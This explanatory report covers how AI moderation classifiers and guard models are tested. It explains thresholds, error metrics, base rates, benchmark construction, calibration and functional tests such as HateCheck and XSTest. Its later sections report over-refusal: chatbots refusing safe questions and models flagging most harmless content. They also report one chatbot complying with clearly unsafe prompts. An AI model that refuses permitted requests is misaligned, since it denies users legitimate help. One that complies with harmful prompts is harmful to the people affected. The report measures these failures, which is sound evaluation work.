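# How AI Moderation Systems Are Tested, and Whether the Tests Predict Less Harm

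## How moderation systems decide and how their errors are counted

AI moderation systems decide whether a piece of content, such as a social media post, a user's prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, breaks a written policy. Social media companies adopted them because people could not read everything that users upload. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day by late 2021, according to a disclosure by its Oversight Board cited in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Companies that run chatbots now use similar systems alongside their models.

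Developers usually compare these systems by test scores. They run each system on a set of items that people have already labelled as violating or harmless, and count how often its decisions match the labels. The people who deploy the systems, however, want fewer users to be harmed. A good score is some evidence of that, but a lot has to happen after a correct flag before anyone is better off.

### Three kinds of system

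A *moderation classifier* scores how likely a piece of content is to break a policy. OpenAI offers developers a free one that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. It scores a single frame from a war film above 0.8 for violence. A film archive would keep that frame but a children's app would not, so OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. Perspective, an older classifier that publishers and platforms used to score comments, will go out of service at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

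A *guard model* screens the prompts sent to an AI system, its replies, or both. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) illustrate why prompts and replies need separate judgements with an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under the category of criminal planning. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained for this job, first outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" and then lists any categories violated. The probability the model assigns to that first word is the score.

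A *generative moderator* is a language model that reads a written policy together with the content, then gives a verdict and often a reason. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such model. A developer writes the policy, which sets out what counts as a violation and what does not, with a few borderline examples. In a sample output from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model marks a text as violating the policy, cites two rule numbers, gives its confidence as "high" and explains in one sentence that the text dehumanises a protected group by comparing its members to animals.

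A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled under the policy. It learns an approximation of whatever rule the labelers followed, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. A generative moderator takes the policy text as input, so the policy team can change the policy by editing the text. Generative moderators are slower and need more computing power, so OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the relevant content to its reasoning model.

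These categories overlap. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that accepts a new list of policies with each request and can write out its reasoning before each verdict, or skip the reasoning when it predicts that a case is easy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) instead asked models for a short explanation and verbatim quotes from the policy only after they had given their decisions. An explanation written after the decision can help a reviewer check the verdict, but it cannot have led to it.

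### From a score to an action

A user of a large social network might post a comment that compares an ethnic group to animals. In the typical process that Ofcom describes, the service first checks the comment against databases of known violating material. It finds no match and publishes the comment within seconds. A classifier then gives the comment a score, such as 0.83.

Once content has a score, the platform needs a rule for what to do with it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether content is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it less prominently) or send it to human reviewers. The scores that divide these actions are called thresholds. Suppose this network automatically deletes anything that scores 0.95 or above, and demotes anything from 0.70 up to 0.95 and queues it for human review.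 The comment that scored 0.83 would stay online, but less visibly, while it waits for a reviewer.

How long the comment waits for review depends on the queue. Meta orders items by how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the item and how likely it is to break the rules. These criteria can conflict. Ofcom gives the example of a highly abusive item with 100 views an hour and a milder one that is less certain to break the rules but has 10,000 views an hour and rising. There is no neutral way to decide which the reviewer should open first. Once a reviewer confirms the violation, the service removes the comment, and its author can usually appeal. People do a shrinking share of this work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the high-impact decisions, such as final rulings on appeals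 against disabled accounts.

Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but most guard models judge only finished replies, so the user may have read the harmful part before the guard model checks it. For this reason, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a guard model with a version that checks the text as it appears.

Where should the threshold go? Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, write the rule compactly:

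flag the item if P(violation | policy, content) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold, which developers choose on a separate labelled set to meet a target, such as a limit on wrongful flags or on total cost. Lowering τ catches more violations but also flags more harmless content. The Qwen Team's model offers a coarse version of the same choice. It sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator picks a strict mode that treats controversial items as unsafe or a loose mode that treats them as safe. OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating when it updates the underlying model.

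Thresholds are harder to set for language models that reason before answering. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model states it, so the probability attached to the verdict is close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold τ from 0.4 to 0.6 then changes almost no decisions. Liu and colleagues address this by having the model reason through the same item several times and averaging the probabilities, which spreads the scores out again.

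### Counting the errors

Once the threshold is fixed, every labelled item falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are violating items that the system flags, and false negatives (FN) are violating items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | In words | Formula |
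|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of violating items that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Miss rate | Share of violating items that it does not flag | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really violate | TP / (TP + FP) |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
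| Accuracy | Share of all items that it gets right | (TP + TN) / all items |

Leaderboards most often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is low when either one is low (precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5), but it does not show which. A service mainly worried about silencing its users would want a different system from one mainly worried about missing threats, yet both systems could have the same F1. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, makes this objection to both F1 and accuracy, and reports false alarm and miss rates separately. Hu also explains that test builders often use equal numbers of harmful and benign items because a system that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful ones.

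Two further measures do without a threshold and grade the ranking that the scores produce. To draw an ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), one lowers the threshold step by step and plots recall against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve, ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

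ROC AUC = P(violating score > harmless score) + ½ P(equal scores)

A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5. *Average precision* comes from going down the list from the highest score. At each violating item one notes the precision among everything so far, and then takes the mean of those values:

average precision = (1/n) × (sum of the precision at each of the n violating items)

A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, meaning the share of items in the data that violate the policy.

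ROC AUC and average precision respond differently when harmless items become more common. Suppose five items are ranked, from the top, as violating, harmless, harmless, violating, harmless. Of the six possible pairs of one violating and one harmless item, four are in the right order, so ROC AUC is 0.67. Precision is 1 at the first violating item and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. If ten copies replace each harmless item, ROC AUC stays at 0.67, but average precision drops to 0.55 because twenty harmless items now rank above the second violating one. This is why Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives, as they do on most platforms.

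### One system, two base rates

A system with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate looks excellent on a test set where half the items are harmful. With the same error rates on a stream of posts where 0.7% violate the policy, most of the posts it flags are false alarms. The counts below are per 100,000 posts.

| | Half-harmful test set | Stream with 0.7% violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 50,000 | 700 |
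| Harmless posts | 50,000 | 99,300 |
| Violating posts flagged | 45,000 | 630 |
| Violating posts missed | 5,000 | 70 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2,500 | 4,965 |
| All flags | 47,500 | 5,595 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 11.3% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

Nothing about the system has changed between the columns. Recall looks only at violating posts and the false alarm rate only at harmless ones, as Siblini (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, points out, so the mixture does not affect them. Precision draws on both groups. With b for the base rate:

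precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

If the service deleted everything above this threshold, it would take down almost eight harmless posts for each violating one. Accuracy is still higher on this stream than on a half-and-half test set, and it would be even higher, at 99.3%, if the system flagged nothing. To reach 90% precision on this stream without losing recall, the system could raise only 70 false alarms among the 99,300 harmless posts, a false alarm rate of about 0.07%. A half-and-half test set of a few hundred items is too small to distinguish that rate from zero.

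Adding a second stage can raise precision while lowering recall. Suppose the 5,595 flagged posts go to another model that has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate on them. It would pass on about 567 violating posts and 248 harmless ones, for a precision near 70%, while recall over the two stages together would fall to 81%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes, when both may well misclassify the same joke.

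Some researchers instead measure recall at a fixed precision. Liu and colleagues use recall at 90% precision, which is the share of violations a system catches when at most one flag in ten is wrong. This is close to what an operator needs to know, but it also holds only for the base rate of the data used to measure it.

So a balanced test set need not be misleading. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends taking recall and the false alarm rate from the test and using them to compute precision at the service's actual base rate. This works only if both rates also hold for live content, and there are three common reasons why they might not.

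*Label noise* means errors in the labels that developers use to train or score a system. If a labeller mistakenly marks a threat as harmless, the test counts a system's correct decision to flag it as an error. Annotator disagreement, meaning lasting differences of opinion between labellers, is a separate problem because more careful labelling does not remove it.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data the system processes in use. It can happen when users coin new slang and code words or when companies rewrite their policies. The correct label for a post can change even if its text stays the same.

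*Robustness* is how well a system's performance holds up when content is reworded, disguised or unfamiliar. In an example from Meta, one image is a screenshot of a false headline about public health, with a computer's menu bar along the top. Another image looks nearly identical, but two small word changes make the headline accurate. A robust system would catch the screenshot and leave the accurate version alone.

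### From a flag to less harm

Even if the recall figure is right and remains accurate in use, moderation reduces harm only if the system detects the item, the system or a reviewer acts in time, fewer people see the item than otherwise would have, and someone behaves differently or is injured less as a result.

Recall measures detection, not how quickly the platform acts. If the comment that scored 0.83 draws 10,000 views an hour even after demotion and waits six hours for a reviewer, it will have 60,000 views by the time it comes down, but it would still count as a success in a test set.

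Ofcom observes that services generally design their moderation processes to limit users' exposure to violating content, without guaranteeing that nobody can reach it. Counts of removed posts are a poor measure of exposure, because a removed post may have had a million views or none. Some companies also publish prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content.

*Behaviour and injury* are the hardest to observe. Someone protected from an abusive post on one site may see the same abuse on another, and a person refused by one chatbot may ask a different one. Policies also do not prohibit exactly the content that causes harm. Services ban spam that is merely annoying, and even perfect enforcement would leave some harm because some content that users find harmful breaks no rule.

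Each kind of evidence observes its own stretch of this chain.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Detection, on items that someone selected and labelled beforehand |
| Controlled variations in wording | Detection, and which changes to an item make it fail |
| Relabelling studies | No link directly; they check the answers used to score detection |
| Random samples of real traffic | Detection at the real base rate |
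| Outside audits | Detection and action on a live service, sometimes with the delay |
| Platforms' own measurement | Exposure, and the errors in enforcement decisions |
| Company figures and incident reports | Actions taken, and single cases in which injury followed a failure |
| Causal experiments | Exposure, behaviour or injury, compared with what happens under less or different moderation |

A moderation system can catch most violating posts and still prevent very few harmful views. For example, nine of ten violating posts might get 100 views each if left up, while the tenth would get 50,000. A system that removes the nine before anyone sees them but misses the tenth has 90% recall, yet it prevents only 900 of 50,900 harmful views, or less than 2%.

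## Fixed test sets and leaderboards

Most published scores for moderation systems come from fixed test sets, also called benchmarks. A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on one or more of these sets. The scores depend partly on how good the systems are and partly on choices made by whoever built the test, and some of those choices can change the ranking.

### How a benchmark is put together

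One source of test items is real use. Researchers collected ToxicChat from the public's conversations with Vicuna, an open chatbot. It holds 10,166 samples, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). The test set in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* came from 1.14 billion posts on the social network Bluesky and 11.9 million labels from Bluesky's own moderation service. To look for violations that Bluesky had missed, the researchers picked the 1,000 unmoderated posts that most resembled moderated ones. For harmless items, they took 1,000 posts from verified accounts of organisations, where violations should be rare.

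Other builders write the items by hand or have a language model generate them. *Poly-Guard* (2025), also known as GuardSet-X, uses written safety policies from several domains to generate content that violates them and matching harmless items. Each violation is therefore tied to a written rule, which is not true of most sets. But generated text may be easier to judge than what people write. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a repeat of an earlier test of hate speech detectors, found that most detectors' F1 scores were at least 0.1 lower on human-written samples than on text from language models. The two sets also differ in other ways, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

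Five sets turn up again and again:

| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Prompts paired with chatbot replies, which people labelled under 14 categories of harm |
| ToxicChat | Real users' prompts to Vicuna; about 7% of the test portion is toxic |
| WildGuard | About 1,725 test items, synthetic and human-written, including disguised attacks, with labels for the prompt, the reply and whether the chatbot refused |
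| Aegis | Prompts and conversations labelled under a fine-grained list of safety categories |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones |

WildGuard and Aegis are also the names of guard models, which their developers trained on related data.

Each set has its own labels, so anyone who combines several must translate them into "flag" or "do not flag". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) follows a typical rule: any label meaning harmful, toxic, policy-violating or deserving of a refusal becomes "unsafe". This combines different questions, because a prompt that a chatbot should refuse is not necessarily a post that a forum should delete. The sets also use different categories of harm. One set described in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) has 19, including copyright issues and environmental damage. A guard model whose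 own policy permits such content will score lower for following that policy.

A benchmark that reuses another dataset's labels may also apply them to something they weren't meant to describe. In BeaverTails, each label applies to a prompt and its reply together. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) evaluated only prompts, yet 11,553 of its unsafe items came from BeaverTails.

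Sometimes the source label is a number, and the benchmark's builder has to choose a cut-off. In ToxiGen, people rated the toxicity of statements about social groups on a scale of 1 to 5. For the Safety-Flag benchmark, Hu labelled statements that scored 4 or 5 "flag" and those that scored 1 or 2 "do not flag", and left out those that scored 3. This makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it removes the borderline statements, which are probably the hardest for a live system to classify.

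Harsh and colleagues had to make a similar choice for 67,521 text samples that carried toxicity scores from Perspective. They counted scores above 0.5 as unsafe, which labelled 54.7% of their whole benchmark unsafe. A cut-off of 0.3 would have raised that share to 90.6%, and 0.7 would have lowered it to about 24%. The model Qwen Guard has an F1 of 0.82 with the 0.3 cut-off and 0.49 with the 0.7 cut-off, though its verdicts are identical. A rule that flags everything would score 0.95 with the 0.3 cut-off.

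Test sets also differ in their balance of harmful and harmless items. Hu took about 100 of each from every source. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) instead sampled 20,000 online comments and 5,000 chatbot conversations at random and kept the original mixture of labels. Both choices are defensible, but F1 depends on the mixture, so F1 scores from the two designs are not comparable.

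The last choice is how to average scores across test sets. *RealGuard* (2026) weights each set by its number of items. On five sets of chatbot replies, this gives Llama Guard 3 an average F1 of 65.1% and a competitor, Roblox Guard, 81.4%, a gap of about 16 points. If each set counted equally, the averages would be 71.7% and 82.1%, and the gap would shrink to about 10 points. Llama Guard 3 scores 45% on one set and 90% on another, so its average depends heavily on how the sets are weighted.

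### Large comparisons of guard models

Poly-Guard tested 19 guard models on its policy-based items and reported recall, the false alarm rate and F1. It left out measures that don't depend on a threshold because several commercial services, such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, return a verdict without a score. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison depends on the threshold each vendor chose. A service with low recall might detect harmful content well but have a threshold set to limit false alarms.

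A buyer also needs to know how long a check takes and what it costs. *BELLS-O* (2026) covers both, along with detection and false alarms, for 28 systems from 17 providers, including general language models used as moderators. It describes existing benchmarks as often biased towards vendors. Its test of chatbot replies has 100 harmful prompt-and-reply pairs in each of 11 categories, and performance varies a lot between categories. Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the hate speech pairs and 86% of the cyber-related pairs. OpenAI's free classifier detected 90% of the cyber-related pairs and 46% of the privacy pairs.

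With 100 items per category, these figures are still rough. The 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard 4's detection rate on hate speech runs from 33% to 52%. Qwen3Guard, in its strict mode, detected 85%, with an interval from 77% to 91%. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could easily explain a difference of five points.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, in partnership with NVIDIA. Four of NVIDIA's own guard models were among the systems tested, some in several configurations. Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent, and it published its settings and every prompt it used. The test sets are also public, so a sceptic can rerun most of the comparison. This is a better safeguard against bias than the firm's assurance, but it doesn't rule out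 a choice of test sets that favours NVIDIA's models.

Artificial Analysis tested each model on the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. It did not test them on chatbot replies. Its headline score averages the F1 scores from the three sets with equal weight, so that ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, does not dominate. But F1 depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe, which differs between the sets, so the average is hard to interpret. With the same 90% recall and 5% false alarm rate, a model would get an F1 score of 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and 0.70 on ToxicChat, where 7% are. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed, which are more useful.

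Testing generative moderators is further complicated by the need to write a policy for them. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, with an explicit exception for harmless mentions of sensitive topics. Harsh and colleagues gave the same family of models a separate policy for each category of harm. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares Iris, a guard model for reviewing conversations, with competing models that were given Iris's own policy. It reports that Iris had the highest F1 of any model tested, 88.8% on user requests, against 88.5% for the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That margin is so small that the use of Iris's policy could easily have determined which model ranked first.

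### Ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 items, far more than most tests use. They ranked the models by recall, the share of unsafe items caught, arguing that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content. The top model, Qwen Guard, has 4 billion parameters and caught 84% of unsafe items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, caught 25%.

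The published figures can also be used to calculate how often each model flagged safe content. For comparison, the table adds a rule that flags everything.

| System | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 0.71 |
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31.2% | 74.9% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33.2% | 72.9% | 0.73 |
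| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 82.2% | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% | 80.7% | 0.38 |

Qwen Guard ranked fifth on accuracy even though it flagged almost half of the safe items. On a stwhere 1% of content is harmful, it would raise about 45,600 false alarms and catch 840 violations per 100,000 items. A rule that flags everything would beat every model on recall and rank seventh on F1, ahead of eight of the fourteen models.

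Its first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its middle category, "controversial," as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model's recall would have fallen from 84% to 47%, its false alarm rate from 46% to about 7%, and its rank from first to tenth. So the ranking reflects the choice of settings as much as the differences between models. Harsh and colleagues argue that catching more harm outweighs the extra false alarms, but that already assumes recall matters most.

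The argument is still partly right. Ranking by precision alone would have put ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard first and second, although one missed over half of the unsafe items and the other missed three quarters. Some services should accept many false alarms. Artificial Analysis recommends favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and favouring fewer false alarms for social platforms and creative tools. Neither recommendation supports ranking by recall without a limit on false alarms. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of guard models that handle text, images and other media, shows the danger of doing so. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored a fairly high 80.3 out of 100 for safety but only 11.7 for avoiding over-sensitivity, because it classified many harmless queries as harmful.

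A fairer method is to fix one error rate and compare models on the other. After comparing F1 scores, the Iris developers also compare how many violations each model catches while flagging no more than 5% of safe items. That is still a loose limit for a large platform. If 1% of content is harmful, a model within the limit could wrongly flag almost five safe items for every violation on the platform, including the violations it misses.

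All of this requires safe items. Harsh and colleagues took unsafe items from four sources but safe items from only one of them, all text samples that Perspective gave a low toxicity score. They used no safe items from the other three sources, so no flag there could be wrong. All 14 models therefore have a precision of exactly 100% on those sources, including one that caught just 2% of the items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers note the single source of safe items as a possible bias. It isn't clear why they describe BeaverTails as purely harmful, since Hu took about 100 safe items from it.

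A model's false alarm rate also depends on which harmless items a test set contains. In Hu's results, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flags 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which people wrote to provoke false alarms, and 7% of the harmless dialogues in ToxiChat (a Reddit-based set distinct from ToxicChat). The rate would probably be even lower on posts from verified organisations. None of these rates predicts how often the model would wrongly flag an ordinary user.

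Comparing the two studies shows the same thing for a whole model. WildGuard has a false alarm rate of 33% and a miss rate of 26% in Harsh and colleagues' results, compared with 13% and 11% in Hu's. Some of the difference may come from WildGuard's training data, which overlaps with one of Hu's test sets.

### Safety-Flag and the direction of errors

Hu designed Safety-Flag to measure separately what a single score combines. It has about 1,400 items, roughly 200 from each of seven existing sets: BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat, ToxiGen and Ethics (a collection of everyday moral judgements). Every model is tested on the same items. General-purpose models answer each item as a multiple-choice question, with (A) for flag and (B) for do not flag, and output a confidence level. Guard models answer in their own formats.

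To check the translation of labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the benchmark's labels. Their agreement with the benchmark was high, with Cohen's kappas of 0.89 and 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The exception was Aegis, where agreement fell to 0.68 and 0.61 even though the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. This suggests a problem with the labels or the policy for that set.

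The table gives results for eight of the general-purpose models. These models are older and mostly small, so the results are more useful for showing what a score can hide than for judging the best moderators available in late 2026.

| Model | Macro-F1 | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.853 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.843 | 5.7% | 24.9% |
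| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Hu calls the false alarm rate minus the miss rate *error direction*. It is +0.77 for Llama and −0.44 for OLMo.

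Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful items and one for finding harmless ones. Ordinary F1 is only the first of these. At these error rates, it would be about 0.67 for Llama and about 0.59 for OLMo, which reverses their order under macro-F1. A leaderboard that does not specify its version of F1 therefore omits information that can change the ranking.

Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini have similar leaderboard scores, 0.824 and 0.843. On a service with 100,000 items, 1,000 of them harmful, Gemma would raise about 26,900 false alarms and miss 75 harmful items, while gpt-4.1-mini would raise about 5,600 and miss 249. Gemma would therefore catch 174 more violations but raise roughly 21,300 more false alarms, or about 122 for each additional catch.

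Whether that is worth it depends on the relative cost of the two errors, which Hu writes as follows, with b for the base rate and λ for how many false alarms one miss is worth:

cost = (1 − b) × false alarm rate + b × λ × miss rate

At a base rate of 1%, Gemma is the better choice only if λ is above 122. If half of all content were harmful, λ would only need to be above 1.24. Hu also reports that OLMo has the lowest cost among the general models when 5% or less of content is harmful. But when the base rate is 1% and λ is 1, meaning a miss is no worse than a false alarm, OLMo's cost is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. Under those conditions, a service would do better without any of these models. At the same base rate, gpt-4.1-mini is better than flagging nothing only if λ is above about 7.5.

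The direction of each model's errors stays the same when Hu drops any one of the seven sources, and the rates change very little with different random seeds. The direction is less stable when the answer format changes. When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three of the sets, so that (A) meant do not flag, the direction reversed in four of the twelve combinations. OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items in Ethics to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate there rose from 3% to 73%. Llama still flagged too much after the swap, but its false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, so part of the 85% figure seems to come from a bias toward the letter A. Hu keeps the letters fixed across models, which makes the comparison consistent, but a company that asked for a plain yes or no might see quite different rates.

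Dedicated guard models raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models. On the six test sets other than Ethics, the four guard models have false alarm rates of 4% to 19%, while the six open general-purpose models average 33%, a figure that Llama pushes up. The guard models' miss rates vary much more, from 11% for WildGuard to 50% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, though this might not matter to a developer who wants to detect only those four types.

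### Calibration and human review

Companies often want to send uncertain cases to people, which requires a useful measure of certainty. A model is well *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. To measure this, Hu sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

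Calibration error ranges from 0.127 for OLMo to 0.368 for Llama, and all six open general-purpose models are overconfident. Hu cites *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models* as finding similar overconfidence in nine guard models on twelve test sets. OLMo has one of the lowest errors of the six but the highest miss rate, so good calibration doesn't imply good moderation. The average can also hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. Llama's calibration error is 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones.

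Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce calibration error. It converts the model's probability into log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. Hu fits T on half of the items and tests it on the other half. For Gemma, the best T is about 6.2, which turns a 99% probability into 68%. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, depending on the model. It changes no verdicts, because dividing log-odds by a positive number cannot move a probability across 50%.

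Hu concludes that a company can get calibrated thresholds by fitting T on a validation set. But that set would need the same share of harmful content as the company's live content. Suppose half of a test set is harmful, and an item's 90% probability of being a violation is correct there. If only 1% of live content is harmful, and the content is otherwise similar, the same item has about an 8% chance of being a violation.

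Choosing what people should review is a separate problem because it depends on how the items are ordered by confidence, not on the size of the probabilities. If a model's mistakes are among its least confident answers, reviewers who check those answers will find them. Hu removed the less confident half of each model's answers and measured the error rate on the rest. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and Gemma's from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7% because many of its mistakes were among its more confident answers. Removing a random half would not have lowered any of these rates.

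Low confidence helps identify errors worth reviewing, though much better for some models than for others. But half of all content on a large platform is far more than people could review. If they review only the fifth on which the model is least confident, the error rate on the rest is 12.6% for Gemma and 29.0% for OLMo. The confidence ratings a model gives when asked for a number from 1 to 10 are better calibrated than its internal probabilities, but worse for deciding what to review first. A company might reasonably use the ratings for reporting and the probabilities for its review queue.

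### The case for fixed sets

Fixed test sets take little work to reuse. Once the labels exist, testing another model on Safety-Flag requires about 1,400 short answers from it, and fewer would be enough for some purposes, such as ranking models. When Hu repeatedly drew 100 items from each source, the five models in the main ranking came out in the same order every time. Fixed sets also make tests repeatable. Hu published the identity of every item and each model's answer to it, so other researchers can check the results or add a new model without running the old ones again.

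The greatest advantage of a fixed test set is that two systems can judge exactly the same items. Comparisons of live services lack this control because each service has its own users and policies. Suppose one system gets 165 of 200 items right and another gets 150. If they judged separate samples, the difference of 7.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be luck. If they judged the same 200 items, and only the first system was right on 20 of them and only the second on 5, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, because the items that both got right or both got wrong would no longer add noise.

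An operator can use such a comparison to reject a model that flags most harmless content, or to check whether an update has made a system worse. The test items don't have to match live traffic perfectly for these uses, but they must require decisions similar to those the system will make. The comparison can also be unfair if one system was trained on the test items, which is possible when the test set is public. The WildGuard and Aegis guard models were trained on data that overlaps with the test sets of the same names, so Hu reports their results on those sets separately.

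## Tests that alter the wording or use unseen prompts

A score on a fixed test set shows how often a system is wrong, but not which features of the items led to the errors. To find out, researchers change one feature of an item and compare the system's verdicts before and after. The verdict should change if the edit changes the correct answer, and stay the same if it doesn't, as with a paraphrase or a typo.

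### Small edits that change the correct answer

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test hate speech classifiers with functional tests, a method from software engineering in which a batch of short cases checks one narrow ability. To choose the abilities, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that systems flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain different kinds of hate speech and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped cases with unclear labels, leaving 3,728 cases.

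One test uses sentences that call a protected group scum or a pest, and a matching test uses sentences in which someone quotes such a statement and objects to it. Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, got 98.6% of the first test right and 15.6% of the second. It was reacting mostly to the hateful phrase, whether the speaker endorsed it or objected to it. The pattern was similar for slurs. Perspective caught 66% of hateful uses but correctly passed only 28% of reclaimed uses, where members of a group use the word about themselves.

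The overall score is less informative because 68.8% of the cases are hateful, so a rule that flags everything would score 68.8%. Perspective scored 76.6%, and two classifiers that the researchers had trained on tweets scored 63.2% and 60.2%, worse than flagging everything.

Many of the sentences come from templates in which only the name of the group changes. One of the tweet-trained classifiers was right on 35% of these cases when they were about women, and on 69% to 74% for each of six other groups. The sentences are otherwise identical, so the name of the group must explain the gap.

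Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a HateCheck test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. The test cases are short English sentences with no surrounding conversation, and they do not change as slang does. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages, but neither suite replaces testing on real posts.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method to find chatbots that refuse too much. It pairs its 250 safe questions with clearly unsafe versions that differ by as small an edit as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. There are only 200 unsafe prompts because in four of the ten categories one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast for two safe ones.

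The contrasts are necessary because a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions. One version of Mistral-7B refused only 4 of the 250 safe questions, two of them in part, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Llama 2, with Meta's original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. The suite's labels show what a chatbot should refuse, which may differ from what a particular guard model's policy prohibits.

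Scoring each prompt separately throws away some of what the pairs could show. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* deals with harm that arises from text and images together, but its two measures work for any matched pairs with opposite labels. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) defines them as follows:

flip rate = pairs that get two different verdicts / all pairs

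correct flip rate = pairs in which both verdicts are right / all pairs

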